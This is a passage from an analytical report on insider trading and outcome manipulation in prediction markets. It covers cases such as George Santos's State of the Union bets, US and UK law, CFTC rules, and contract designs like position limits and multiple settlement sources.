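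Planning is more worrying, because a bet could influence the trader's advice. Suppose a planner who holds Yes contracts comes to think that the team needs another month of preparation. If he says so and his superiors agree, his contracts expire worthless. He therefore has a financial reason to keep quiet at the expense of his comrades' safety, and his colleagues don't know it. Prosecutors have not accused Van Dyke of slanting his advice, and nobody could easily detect it if a planner did. The conflict would have been worse if Van Dyke had bought No, because he would then have profited from the operation's failure.

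Regulators said Gabriel Perez, who used to operate President Trump's teleprompter, used his advance view of speeches to trade "mention markets", contracts on whether a speaker will use a given word. He agreed to give back more than $100,000 and pay another $65,000, according to NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*. He knew the script, though the president often departs from it. He also ran the machine that displayed the script, so he might have been able to add or drop a word, but the settlement as NPR describes it concerns only his advance knowledge.

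### George Santos and the State of the Union

George Santos, a former congressman, bet on himself. In February 2026 Kalshi listed a contract on whether he would attend the president's State of the Union address on the 24th. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) sets out what the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, found:

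| February 2026 | What Santos posted | Price of Yes afterward | What he traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12th to 22nd | | | Bought Yes |
| 22nd | Asked whether to wear a muted suit or a bedazzled one | Rose sharply within hours | Sold all his Yes contracts |
| 23rd | Called his trip a nightmare and suggested that weather might cancel the address | Fell substantially | |
| 23rd, hours later | Insisted in a video that he would attend | Rose | Began buying No about 40 minutes later |
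| 24th | Wrote that he was watching from an airport television | Fell | Sold his No contracts |

He made about $17,500 through his posts, which moved the price far more than his own orders would have. Each time, he profited from the gap between what he told the public and what he knew or planned. Anyone who took his video at face value made a worse forecast, so the price was less useful to readers than if he had never opened an account.

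It is less clear that Santos changed the event. Benzinga's *George Santos Bet Against His Own State of the Union Attendance* (2026) reports that a canceled flight kept him away and that he switched his bet to No afterward. If he had no other way to reach Washington, he already knew the outcome when he bought No and could no longer decide it. If he could still have caught another flight, his No contracts gave him a reason not to. NPR reports that he bet against his attendance before he posted the video, while Akin Gump says he started 40 minutes after posting it. In both accounts, the video made No contracts cheaper.

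Santos resembles the minister who hides her decision so that the price stays near 50 cents. His attendance was a small matter that he could have settled with one honest post. Instead, he kept it in doubt for two days and traded on both sides of the market.

In a settlement the CFTC announced on July 31, 2026, Santos agreed to give up his $17,500 profit, pay an equal penalty and accept a three-year ban from the markets the agency oversees. He admitted no wrongdoing, and his lawyer said he had chosen a quick resolution over costly litigation, according to Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026). Kalshi, which had spotted and reported the trades, later banned him for life and fined him $71,356. The penalty and the fine together came to about five times his profit.

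### The chief executive who read out the list

At the end of an earnings call on October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had been following a prediction market on what Coinbase would say. He then recited the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". People had bet about $84,000 on Kalshi and Polymarket on which words would be said during the call. Armstrong later described his remark as a spontaneous joke, prompted by a link that a colleague had posted in a chat.

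Nobody has shown that Armstrong or his colleagues had money in the market. He had complete control over the outcome and lost nothing by deciding it. Everyone who had bought No on a word he added lost, and everyone who had bought Yes won, for a reason unrelated to Coinbase's business.

The joke also destroyed any information investors could have gotten from the contracts. An investor might care whether a company's managers mention staking, a way of earning income on cryptocurrency, because it hints at where they expect to make money. An executive who reads the word from a list of bets gives no such hint. A ban on trading by people who could decide the outcome would not have helped, since as far as anyone knows, none of them traded.

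### Candidates who bet on their own races

Kalshi has punished several politicians for trading on their own elections. NPR names three whom Kalshi fined and suspended for three years: Laurie Buckhout, a congressional candidate in North Carolina; Stephen Cloobeck, who according to Kalshi bet $10,000 on his campaign for governor of California, which he later abandoned; and Ben Midgley, who lost a race for governor of Maine. Buckhout called her bet "a dumb mistake". Akin Gump describes two more, a candidate for governor of California who was fined $2,246.36 and a candidate for the US Senate in Virginia who was fined $6,229.30. Kalshi suspended each of them for five years.

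A candidate knows things that other traders don't, such as her private polls and whether she is thinking of dropping out. She can also make sure that she loses, although she can't guarantee a win.

Candidates who are likely to win can profit most from betting against themselves and withdrawing, but they are also the least likely to do it. If a long shot's Yes contract trades at 3 cents, spending $10,000 on No at 97 cents and withdrawing would gain her only about $300. A favorite trading at 80 cents could spend the same amount on No at 20 cents and gain $40,000 by withdrawing, but she would give up an office she was likely to win. Contracts on whether a candidate will quit by a certain date are more dangerous, because a long shot who has already decided to leave can choose the day to suit her bet.

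Candidates who bet on their own victory have an incentive to campaign harder, but they had that incentive before they bet. The bet can do more harm to the price than to the election. In a market with few traders, a candidate's $10,000 could raise the price enough to make the campaign look stronger than it is, which American politicians were already trying to do a century ago. The published accounts of these cases don't include price histories, so we can't tell whether any of the bets had that effect.

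### A thermometer, a map and a news report

On the evenings of April 6 and April 15, 2026, a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris recorded sudden, brief jumps in temperature. Polymarket had contracts on the day's temperature in Paris, and DL News reports that a handful of new accounts won large bets on those two days. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting volume on each day was more than double the usual level for such contracts that month.

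Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the instrument and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering. NPR (2026) reports that one winning trader deleted his account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Forum users suggested that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. No published evidence shows who touched the sensor, if anyone did, or connects that person to the bets.

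If the suspicion is right, this was settlement manipulation, the same offense as pushing Bitcoin's price in the last ten seconds. The weather itself didn't change, but a trader who had correctly forecast a mild day lost, and the record would score her forecast as a bad one. Pilots also use the temperature readings to work out how much runway they need, and climate researchers use the station's history.

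Many contracts settle on a person's written report instead of an instrument reading, and bettors have targeted those people too. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine that Polymarket has used to settle contracts on the capture of towns. In November 2025 the institute said that someone had made an unauthorized edit to the map. The edit, which the institute then removed, showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad around the time a contract on the town was due to settle. The institute did not say that the person responsible had placed a bet.

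In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the Times of Israel's military correspondent, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. A Polymarket contract depended on whether a missile had struck Israel that day, and an intercepted one would not have counted. Fabian did not change his story, although by his account strangers pressed him to say that only fragments of an intercepted missile had landed, and some threatened to kill him.

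Threatening a correspondent to change a report does more harm than the bettors' losses. A correspondent who gives in misinforms everyone who reads the paper, including people deciding whether to go to a shelter, and one who refuses has to live with the threats. The bettors had no inside knowledge and no influence over the missile, but they only needed to know whose report would settle the contract.

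### Which cases come to light

These cases show what traders can do, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. According to NPR, most of the criminal cases began with a referral from Kalshi or Polymarket, so they reflect what the exchanges look for and choose to report. The soldier's arrest isn't enough to support Polymarket's claim that it was "proof the system works", because nobody knows how many similar traders the system missed.

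The offenders who got caught were also unusually easy to catch. Kalshi can compare the candidates' names in its contract titles with its list of customers. Santos publicly announced his travel plans while he traded on them. The accounts linked to Van Dyke and Spagnuolo won large sums on questions that journalists were already watching. An official who tells her brother-in-law to bet $2,000 on an obscure appointment would be harder to catch.

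Suppose exchanges catch half of all candidates who bet on themselves and one in 50 officials who trade through a relative (both rates are invented). If the public record shows ten candidates and one official, the true numbers would be about 20 candidates and 50 officials, so the offense that appears ten times as common would actually be the less common one.

Winning bets also attract more scrutiny than losing ones. Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Kalshi was examining a handful of small long-shot bets that had correctly picked Katie Zacharia as the next White House press secretary. Such bets could come from a leak or from luck. Reporters had no reason to ask who had bet on the other possible names and lost, even if some of those bettors had acted on a tip that turned out to be wrong.

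Traders who could decide the outcome are probably the hardest to count. Santos left a trail of posts that the CFTC could compare with his trades minute by minute. Someone who quietly delays an ordinary decision by a week to profit from a bet leaves no comparable evidence, unless an investigator already knows about the bet.

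## What law and exchange rules forbid

Under US law, the legality of a trade in an event contract depends mainly on whether the trader deceived someone or breached a duty. The trade's effect on the forecast doesn't matter. A contract on a regulated exchange such as Kalshi is a derivative, like a wheat future, and derivatives law has always allowed some trading on private information.

### A duty to the source of the secret

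The main federal rule is the CFTC's Rule 180.1. It prohibits deceptive schemes, misleading statements and other fraud in connection with swaps, futures and commodity trades, according to *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026). A trader who knows something that would move the price has to disclose it only if her own statements would otherwise mislead people.

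Derivatives law is so permissive because companies need to be able to hedge without revealing their plans. For example, a grain company that plans to buy a lot of wheat may buy futures first to protect itself against a rise in the price. If it had to announce its plans beforehand, the price would rise before it could buy the futures.

Trading on private information is unlawful, as misappropriation, when the trader got the information by deception or used it in breach of a duty of trust to its source. The trader owes this duty to the source, so the source can waive it. If Google let an employee bet on its list of top searches, he would not have misappropriated anything, even though his trades would move the price and cost other traders just as much as if he had traded without permission.

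Suppose an employee gives a friend his company's finished ranking, the friend bets on it, and they split the winnings. The employee has breached a duty, but the bet doesn't change the ranking. Now suppose a podcaster buys Yes in a market on whether she will say "pineapple" in her next episode, tells nobody, and says it. She has betrayed no confidence, because the plans were her own, but she controlled the outcome.

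| Trader | Breaches a confidence | Controls the outcome | Rule 180.1 | Kalshi's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who does her own research | No | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| Employee who shares a finished ranking with a friend who bets | Yes | No | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Podcaster who bets on her own words | No | Yes | Unsettled if she misleads nobody | Forbidden |

Levin and colleagues call the employee's kind of trading an "informational risk" and the podcaster's a "structural risk". Rule 180.1 deals much better with informational risk, although structural risk can do more damage to the event.

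### What the CFTC says about people who bet on themselves

The CFTC's enforcement staff addressed both kinds of trader on February 25, 2026, in an advisory reprinted in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026). It described two people whom Kalshi had already punished. One, an editor for a YouTube channel, had bet on a contract related to the channel and probably knew its videos' contents before they came out. The staff said he had potentially misappropriated confidential information.

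The other was the candidate for governor of California who had bet on his own race. The staff said he had potentially used "a manipulative scheme or artifice to defraud", which Rule 180.1 also forbids, but did not accuse him of misusing a secret. An advisory gives only the staff's opinion, and neither case went to court.

The Santos settlement doesn't resolve the podcaster's case either. Foley & Lardner note that the CFTC described the State of the Union contract as one whose underlying event Santos "controlled". But the agency also found that he had made misleading statements and omissions, which Rule 180.1 covers whether or not the trader controls the event, while the podcaster says nothing.

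The CFTC could accuse her of manipulating the price instead. Under the traditional legal test, it would have to show that she could influence the price, that she meant to, and that she caused an "artificial" price, one that legitimate supply and demand would not have produced. If her purchases raised the price from 20 cents to 90 and she then said the word, the price was an accurate forecast. The agency would have to argue that an accurate price can be artificial because the trader herself brought about the outcome. That seems a reasonable reading of the law's purpose, but it fits awkwardly with a test designed for traders who corner markets in commodities such as wheat.

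If a phone maker bets that its own phone will be late and then delays the release, the company has used only its own information, so it would be much harder to prosecute than an employee who made the same bet without permission.

### Two court decisions on secrets as property

Prosecutors often add a wire fraud charge, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property. The federal appeals court in New York has limited this charge in two cases about confidential information.

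In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a consultant obtained advance news of changes in government health payments and passed it to hedge fund traders. The court held that the agency's confidential plans were regulatory information, not its property. In *United States v. Chastain* (2025), an employee of OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, chose which items to feature on its home page and bought some of them shortly before they appeared there. The appeals court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had told jurors that they could convict him even if the information had no commercial value to OpenSea. The appeal was about whether the information was property, not about his power to choose the items.

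After *Chastain*, prosecutors who charge someone with wire fraud for leaking a ranking must show that the secret was commercially valuable to the company. They might argue that the ranking attracts publicity only while it is new. After *Blaszczak*, wire fraud is harder to charge when the secret belongs to the government, even though leaking a military plan early can do far more harm than leaking a ranking early.

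Rule 180.1 does not require the information to be property, but it covers only swaps, futures and commodity trades. That limit is one reason the outcome of the soldier's trial may depend partly on whether event contracts are swaps.

### Stricter limits for federal officials

Congress has made it easier to act against federal officials. Since 2010, the Commodity Exchange Act has barred federal employees from using non-public information from their jobs to trade futures or swaps for personal gain, if the information could affect the price. In 2012 Congress extended the ban to its own members and staff and to the federal courts. Officials also may not pass such information to someone else to trade on. The ban is known as the "Eddie Murphy rule" after the actor's film *Trading Places*, in which traders try to profit from a stolen crop report.

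To enforce the ban on federal officials trading on information from their jobs, the government does not have to prove that the official deceived anyone or took property. The ban probably also covers many officials who decide the outcome themselves, because a cabinet secretary who bought contracts on her own unannounced decision would be using information from her job. It doesn't cover state officials, foreign officials or campaign staff, and investigators still have to prove what an official knew when she traded.

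In March 2026 the CFTC asked the public how this ban should inform its regulation of prediction markets, according to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026). In the same request, according to Mondaq's summary, it asked how to weigh the more reliable prices that informed traders may bring against the risk of manipulation and unfairness.

### Rules about which contracts may exist

So far, rules about contracts have taken more account of the forecast's value than rules about traders have. Under the Commodity Exchange Act's Core Principle 3, an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". This requirement can prevent harm that a ban on insiders would not, such as the losses caused by Brian Armstrong's joke on the Coinbase call.

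An exchange can usually certify that its own contract meets this standard and list it without waiting for approval. During 2026 the CFTC's market oversight staff made self-certification harder for contracts that a few people can influence. O'Boyle (2026), in *CFTC*, reports that the staff issued an advisory on March 12 warning about sports contracts "based on the actions of a single individual or small group". The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) adds that the staff reminded exchanges in the advisory to monitor trading in real time and investigate anomalies.

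A July advisory dealt with settlement manipulation. Staff wanted to review the risk for each settlement source separately because, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains, a contract that pays cash can give traders a reason to tamper with the underlying data. That danger appeared in the Bitcoin contract and, if the suspicions are correct, at the Paris weather station.

The strongest warning came on September 22 and covered contracts on whether a named person will say certain words, attend an event or touch another person. Staff now presume that these contracts are open to manipulation, according to Randall (2026), in *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*. The advisory creates no new legal duty and bans nothing outright, but an exchange has to show that its safeguards are adequate. Staff will consider four things:

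- whether the person has legal or professional obligations that would deter her from manipulating the outcome;
- whether other people could pressure her into it;
- whether outsiders can verify what she did;
- whether the exchange has designed its surveillance and betting limits for that contract, for example by using public records to identify likely insiders.

A contract on what a central banker says at a press conference would do better on these points than one on what the podcaster says. The central banker speaks in public and could lose her job for adding a word to win a bet. The podcaster has no obligation to avoid this, and a listener could offer her $500 to say the word.

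### The June proposal and the December rule

The CFTC can also ban contracts it finds contrary to the public interest, but only if they involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, illegal activity or something similar that the agency names by rule. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), which the agency proposed in June, sets out factors for making that decision and defines "gaming".

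These factors would directly weigh the value of a forecast against the danger of getting it from insiders. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts* (2026) reports that they set a contract's usefulness for hedging and information against the risks of manipulation, unreliable settlement and inside information. The proposal also gave the agency's view of particular subjects:

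| Subject of the contract | View in the June proposal |
|---|---|
| Terrorism, assassination or war | Highly likely to be against the public interest |
| Games of pure chance | Highly likely to be against the public interest |
| Player injuries, referees' decisions, single plays, fights | Likely to be against the public interest |
| Sport below college level | Likely to be against the public interest |
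| Final scores, point differentials and overall statistics | Unlikely to be barred |

The distinction in sport roughly follows how much one person can influence the result, although point shaving also changes a point differential.

On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule under the same title, amending Regulation 40.11 and adding an appendix. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) notes that the press release gave no details of the rule's provisions. It is therefore unclear from the announcement whether the agency kept the proposed factors on manipulation and inside information. Federal rules normally take effect at least 30 days after they appear in the Federal Register, so this one would take effect in January 2027 at the earliest.

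Even if the final rule keeps every factor, Core Principle 3 would remain the main protection for a contract on a product launch or on George Santos's travel plans, because such a contract probably doesn't involve any of the listed activities. Both rules apply only to exchanges registered with the CFTC, so a contract that they keep off Kalshi may still appear on an offshore exchange.

### Names behind the accounts

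An exchange has to know who its traders are to enforce a ban on insiders. On November 23, 2026, the CFTC announced a final rule on data reporting for certain "fully collateralized" event contracts (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). Traders in these contracts put up in advance everything they could lose. The rule, which applies from January 29, 2027, requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026).

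It replaces nine years of temporary letters that excused exchanges from the usual reporting requirements, according to *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026).

Traders' names should make it easier to check whether the owner of a suspicious account works for the company or agency named in a contract, but they won't show whether a relative does. The CFTC also has few people to follow up on what it finds. Randall reports that the commission approved 12 new exchanges between January 2025 and September 2026, while a former enforcement director put the enforcement division's staff at under 100.

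### Kalshi's fines and suspensions

Much of the enforcement therefore falls to the exchanges, whose rules can go further than the law. Kalshi forbids anyone with direct or indirect influence over the outcome of a contract from trading it. That covers the podcaster, a candidate who bets on her own race and an athlete who bets on his own game, whether or not they deceive anyone. Kalshi also bars employees and other affiliates from trading on inside information about the subject of a contract. Polymarket has adopted similar bans.

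Taken literally, a ban on "indirect influence" would bar every voter from trading a contract on their own election. The exchange has to decide how much influence disqualifies a trader, and it can be stricter with a candidate's campaign manager than with one of a million voters.

Kalshi can fine traders, suspend them and refer them to the authorities. It contacted the California candidate the same day that videos appeared to show him betting on himself. It noticed the YouTube editor because his trades were unusually successful, so an insider who deliberately loses some bets might attract less attention.

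For a fine to deter a trader who cares only about money, the chance of detection has to be high enough. If he expects a profit of π and would have to return it and pay a further penalty of F if the exchange caught him, the bet stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds π/(π + F). The published penalties imply these thresholds:

| Trader | Profit | Penalty on top of returning the profit | Chance of detection needed to deter |
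|---|---|---|---|
| California candidate | $246 | $2,000 | 11% |
| YouTube editor | $5,398 | $15,000 | 26% |
| Santos, CFTC settlement alone | $17,570 | $17,500 | 50% |
| Santos, with Kalshi's later fine | $17,570 | $88,856 | 17% |

The calculation leaves out suspensions, legal costs and embarrassment, which may matter more than the fine to someone running for governor. By this calculation, the CFTC's penalty for Santos seems low, because most people who trade through relatives can expect a less than 50% chance of getting caught. Kalshi's fine made the total penalty a much stronger deterrent, but a trader on an exchange that rarely fines anyone would be unlikely to face one.

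### Bills in Congress and the British alternative

Members of Congress introduced more than ten bills on prediction markets between January and September 2026, according to Randall. One of the first came from Representative Ritchie Torres after the Maduro bets. It would bar federal officials from trading contracts on government policy or political outcomes if they have relevant non-public information or could get it through their jobs. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that an official had used a particular secret, which is often the hardest part of a case. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

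Britain treats bets on political events as gambling. Section 42 of the Gambling Act 2005 makes cheating at gambling a crime, and cheating can include deception or interference with the event being bet on. A bettor can be guilty without winning or even improving her chances. In April 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people with offenses connected to bets on the date of the 2024 general election. The case may help show when a bet on inside knowledge counts as cheating.

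The British offense covers rigging an event better than Rule 180.1 does, because its definition includes interference. A prosecutor could accuse the podcaster of interfering with the event by choosing her words to win a bet, without having to show that she betrayed a secret or made a false statement. She could still reply that she was free to say whatever she liked on her own show.

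## Contract designs that admit knowledge and limit influence

None of the main reform proposals would stop an analyst from trading on her own research. They differ in how they treat a podcaster who bets on what she will say, and in whether they would act before anyone can place such a bet or after someone abuses one.

### Let insiders trade, refuse the contract, or punish the trader

Hanson puts accurate prices first. Roytburg describes an anonymous Polymarket trader who made about $300,000 in the last hours of the Biden administration by correctly betting on four presidential pardons. If the trader was an aide who had seen a finished list, people watching the price got early news of the pardons. But an aide who helped write the list could have bet on an unlikely name and then argued for adding it. Hanson's defense of insiders works for the aide who saw a finished list. For people who can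 influence the event, he suggested remedies such as capping their bets.

Macey and Enriques call a contract "corruption-prone" if traders can materially affect the outcome, either themselves or through people they influence. They would have exchanges and the CFTC refuse to list such contracts, but would not restrict lawfully informed traders.

Macey and Enriques take the rule of insurable interest as their model. A British law of 1774 voided life insurance bought by people with no interest in the insured person's life, because such a policy is a bet that gives a stranger a reason to want someone dead. For the same reason, insurers may not sell a homeowner fire cover worth twice the value of her house. The law disallows the contract instead of waiting for a murder or a fire. They think this approach suits prediction markets because the public loses little without a contract on a referee's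 next call, whereas closing the stock market to prevent insider trading would be absurd. Disallowing the contract also avoids having to prove afterward why the referee made the call.

They propose a presumption against contracts on a trader's own acts, officials' discretionary calls, statements or decisions that one person controls, and events that would do grave harm and are of little value to forecast. The presumption also covers contracts whose settlement source someone could corrupt. An exchange could overcome the presumption by showing that safeguards remove the influence, that the stakes are trivial, or that the contract's value for hedging outweighs the danger. They worry less about contracts on a magazine's person of the year because, although few people decide the outcome, cheating would be easy to detect.

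The insurance analogy is only partial. Insurance law requires that the buyer stand to lose something if the event happens. Hardly anyone who bets on an election could meet that requirement, so applying it strictly would close most of the market. Macey and Enriques drop it but keep the concern about incentives. Their test is also debatable. They regard a contract on regime change in Iran as unproblematic, but the contract on Maduro's fall was also about regime change, and one of the soldiers who captured him allegedly held it.

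In *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*, Turk, Holden and Haugh (2026) propose relying on punishment. They would aggressively prohibit changing an event to win a bet, prohibit trading on misappropriated secrets, and allow other advantages, however large. Their example of a legitimate trader is a 21-year-old who flew to San Francisco before the 2026 Super Bowl, timed the national anthem rehearsals from outside the stadium and reportedly made more than $50,000 betting on the anthem's length.

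The bettor did honest research, but the singer could have decided the bet by holding the last note of the anthem. Macey and Enriques would therefore have reason to refuse the contract that Turk and colleagues use as an example of the market working well. Which side is right depends on how easily investigators can detect influence and how much the public needs the forecast. A singer who lingers for two seconds leaves no evidence, and nobody plans around the length of an anthem, so refusing that contract seems better. When cheating leaves evidence and the forecast is useful, punishing cheaters has the advantage of keeping the contract available.

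Mitts and Ofir propose regulating informed trading itself. They would require any operator that serves Americans, wherever it is based, to register, monitor trading and report on it, with special rules for contracts on government data, military and diplomatic operations, and major corporate events. They also want the CFTC to confirm that a soldier or employee who trades on information held in confidence breaches a duty under Rule 180.1, even though event contracts are not securities. Mitts told Columbia Law School that a platform could be legally liable if it knew a customer was repeatedly exploiting inside information and failed to investigate.

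Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that registration covers only operators that submit to it or that the CFTC can pursue abroad. They also acknowledge that rules for particular subjects encourage traders to move to contracts the rules don't cover, which exchanges can create without limit. Their reforms fit the soldier and the Google engineer well, but not the podcaster, who owes nobody a duty of confidence. The reforms and the listing test therefore address mostly different people, and a regulator could adopt both.

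### Keeping deciders out

Exchanges already bar people who can influence an outcome from trading on it. To enforce this, Kalshi may require traders in sensitive markets to disclose their employers, and it scores each market's risk of insider trading and manipulation, according to crypto.news. Parameter reports that in the first quarter of 2026 Kalshi stopped more than 100 suspicious trades and made more than 20 referrals to law enforcement. Those figures don't measure how much it misses.

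Banning the decider from trading harms the forecast most when nobody else knows what she will do. At the phone company, the assistant who has read the memo about the delay can tell the market as much as the head of the product division, but he can't change the launch date. If the company gave him permission to trade, an exchange could admit him and exclude her without making the forecast much worse. He might trade on her behalf, so the company would need a way to check whose money he was using.

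### Counting contracts instead of dollars

A position limit makes influence unprofitable if the most a decider can win is less than it costs her to cause the event. Much depends on what the exchange limits. PredictIt, a small political exchange, used to let each trader invest up to $850 in a contract. Compare that with a limit of 1,000 contracts:

| Price of Yes | Largest gain with $850 invested | Largest gain with 1,000 contracts |
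|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $16,150 | $950 |
| 20 cents | $3,400 | $800 |
| 50 cents | $850 | $500 |
| 80 cents | $212 | $200 |

A dollar limit is weakest for unlikely events, because their contracts are priced low and the same money buys more of them. A limit on the number of contracts caps a trader's winnings at $1 per contract, so a trader limited to 1,000 contracts can't profit by causing the event if doing so would cost her at least $1,000.

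Nechepurenko (2026), in *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, adds that a position limit must cover linked accounts and related contracts. Borrowing can also make it profitable to influence the event. Suppose a trader has $1,000, can raise an event's chance by 15 percentage points, and would bear $600 in costs. She gains 15 cents per contract on average, so she needs more than 4,000 contracts to profit. At 50 cents each, her own money buys only 2,000, so she would have to borrow more than $1,000.

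The evidence on how limits affect accuracy is mixed. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election. Four markets without a tight cap had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, PredictIt, which had one, scored 0.219, and three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. The scores correspond to a chance of victory for Donald Trump of roughly 57% to 59% in those four markets and 53% on PredictIt, but his win in a single race doesn't show which was closer to the true probability.

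Crane and Strumpf's data on individual traders are more persuasive. On PredictIt in 2016, registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans 58%, so people bet partly on the party they preferred. On Kalshi in 2024, traders who had made more than 100 trades supplied 93% of the volume, and the politics of their home areas did not predict how they bet. Crane and Strumpf argue that a cap stops such traders from outweighing partisans. But *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites work by Clinton and Huang suggesting that PredictIt's tighter limits preserved its accuracy.

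Smart and colleagues point out that much of the older evidence that prediction markets are accurate also comes from exchanges with strict position limits. PredictIt's limit had risen to $3,500 by 2025, while some newer exchanges let eligible traders hold positions worth millions.

A tight limit may also drive out outside researchers and leave a market more dependent on insiders than before. The analyst who spends $500 counting shipments of phone parts needs more than 2,500 contracts to make a profit if he gains 20 cents on each, so he gives up if the limit is 1,000. An employee who read the memo for free can still make $200, so she will trade if she thinks nobody will catch her.

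### More people, longer windows and more sources

An exchange can also choose questions that one person can't settle. On a twelve-member committee that needs seven votes to cut interest rates, a member decides the result only if exactly six of the other eleven vote for the cut. If each of the eleven is equally likely to vote either way, that happens 23% of the time. If each has an 80% chance of voting for the cut, it happens 4% of the time. Real members persuade one another, so a respected chair has more influence than these percentages reflect.

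A broader contract may give a less detailed forecast. A contract on a team's record over a season won't help anyone who needs to know about its next penalty, but few people need to know that, so the lost detail often matters little.

Settling a contract on an average price reduces the effect of moving the price at a single moment. Polymarket's Bitcoin contract showed few signs of manipulation after Polymarket began to settle it on a 60-second average. The change lost little useful information, because hardly anyone outside the bet needed the price at one exact instant. Dai and colleagues also recommend longer windows for contracts on asset prices.

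That advice does not apply to contracts on whether something will happen by a deadline. A later deadline gives a decider more days to cause the event, and one success is enough. A contract on the total over the period works better. Someone who can shut down a website for an hour can make sure it fails at least once this year, but she usually has little effect on whether it is down for more than 40 hours.

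Using several settlement sources protects against a corrupted record if the sources are independent. If Polymarket had settled its Paris contracts on the median of three weather stations, someone trying to raise the reading with a hairdryer would have had to heat two of them. The Bitcoin contract's feed averaged several exchanges, but traders could apparently move it by buying on Binance alone, because prices on the exchanges move together. Newspaper reports also aren't independent if they all copy the same correspondent.

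Settling a contract on several sources does almost no harm to the forecast, though settlement may take longer when the sources disagree. The contract should state in advance how such disagreements will be resolved. Extra sources don't help when the trader changes the event itself, since all of them will correctly report what she did.

### Announcing trades in advance

Under Hanson's 2007 proposal for announced trades, an exchange would sort traders into levels by how well informed they were. Traders would have to announce in advance only their trades with people at lower levels. The top levels could include hedge funds and members of Congress as well as company insiders. In 2003, a commission on financial scandals had recommended something similar for insiders' share sales.

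Suppose an insider knows that an event will happen and Yes trades at 20 cents. If she secretly buys 1,000 contracts, she makes $800. If she has to announce the purchase an hour beforehand and others bid the price up to 70 cents, she makes $300. The public gets most of her information before she trades, and the people who sell to her lose less. If she can decide the outcome, the announcement would also expose her conflict of interest, so her employer or opponents could watch what she did next.

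Hanson argued for this scheme but did not test it in an experiment. The scheme's main weakness is that someone betraying a secret won't register as an insider, so the rule can work only for people whose employers let them trade. Even then, a decider might announce a purchase just to raise the price while a friend sells contracts bought earlier.

### Paying for information directly

A sponsor's automated market maker, such as one using Hanson's scoring rule, can pay insiders without relying on amateurs' losses. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) points out that this design also rewards accuracy directly, whereas in other markets a good forecaster needs a suitable betting strategy to profit.

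The sponsor can also set the reward below the cost of causing the event. Suppose a contract opens at 5% and causing the event would cost a decider $10,000. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a scale of about $3,300 keeps her largest possible gain just below that cost. If 5% was the correct probability, a fully informed insider would earn about $660 on average, which may be enough to attract someone who has permission to trade.

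The protection fails if the decider can also place a large bet on another exchange. It is also hard to set when the event is very easy to cause, because an insider's reward then has to be tiny. But a subsidy has an advantage over the other designs, because somebody has to want the forecast enough to pay for it. A health agency might pay for a forecast of the coming flu season, but few people would fund a market on the length of an anthem.

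### A rate decision, a word and an outage

The usefulness of these designs depends on the event, as three contracts show:

| | Central bank's rate decision | Word on an earnings call | Website outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows? | Members and staff have a good idea in the last days | Executives and the people who write the script | Engineers know the weak points; an attacker knows the date |
| Who decides? | Twelve voting members | Anyone who speaks for the company | Employees, contractors and outside attackers |
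| What does causing it cost? | A career and perhaps prison, for partial control | Almost nothing | Perhaps little money, but a risk of prison |
| What could a trader win? | Large sums, here and in interest rate futures | Up to tens of thousands of dollars; people bet $84,000 on the Coinbase call | $49,000 on a $1,000 stake at 2 cents, if others will take the bet |
| Who needs the forecast? | Borrowers, lenders and businesses | A few investors | Customers who depend on the site |

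The next table applies each design to them:

| Design | Rate decision | Word on a call | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar deciders | Practical, since the members are public | Practical, but doesn't prevent a joke | Impossible for outside attackers |
| Position limit | A generous limit is enough | The limit would be close to zero | Fails if traders share the cost of an attack |
| More people | Already the case | Count companies that use the word | Add up downtime across many sites |
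| Averages and longer windows | Unnecessary | Little help | Use total hours over a year |
| Several sources | The official announcement is enough | A recording and a transcript | They would all record a real attack |
| Announced trades | The bank is unlikely to allow them | They would reveal the script | Attackers would not comply |
| Sponsor's subsidy | Unnecessary while many people trade | Hardly anyone would pay | The company could pay its own engineers |

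The contract on the rate decision is the easiest to accept. Macey and Enriques would allow it because businesses could use it to hedge, but they report that few businesses hedge with event contracts so far. The stronger reasons to allow it are that many people use the forecast and no single member controls the vote. The contract also adds little temptation, because a corrupt member could already trade interest rate futures.

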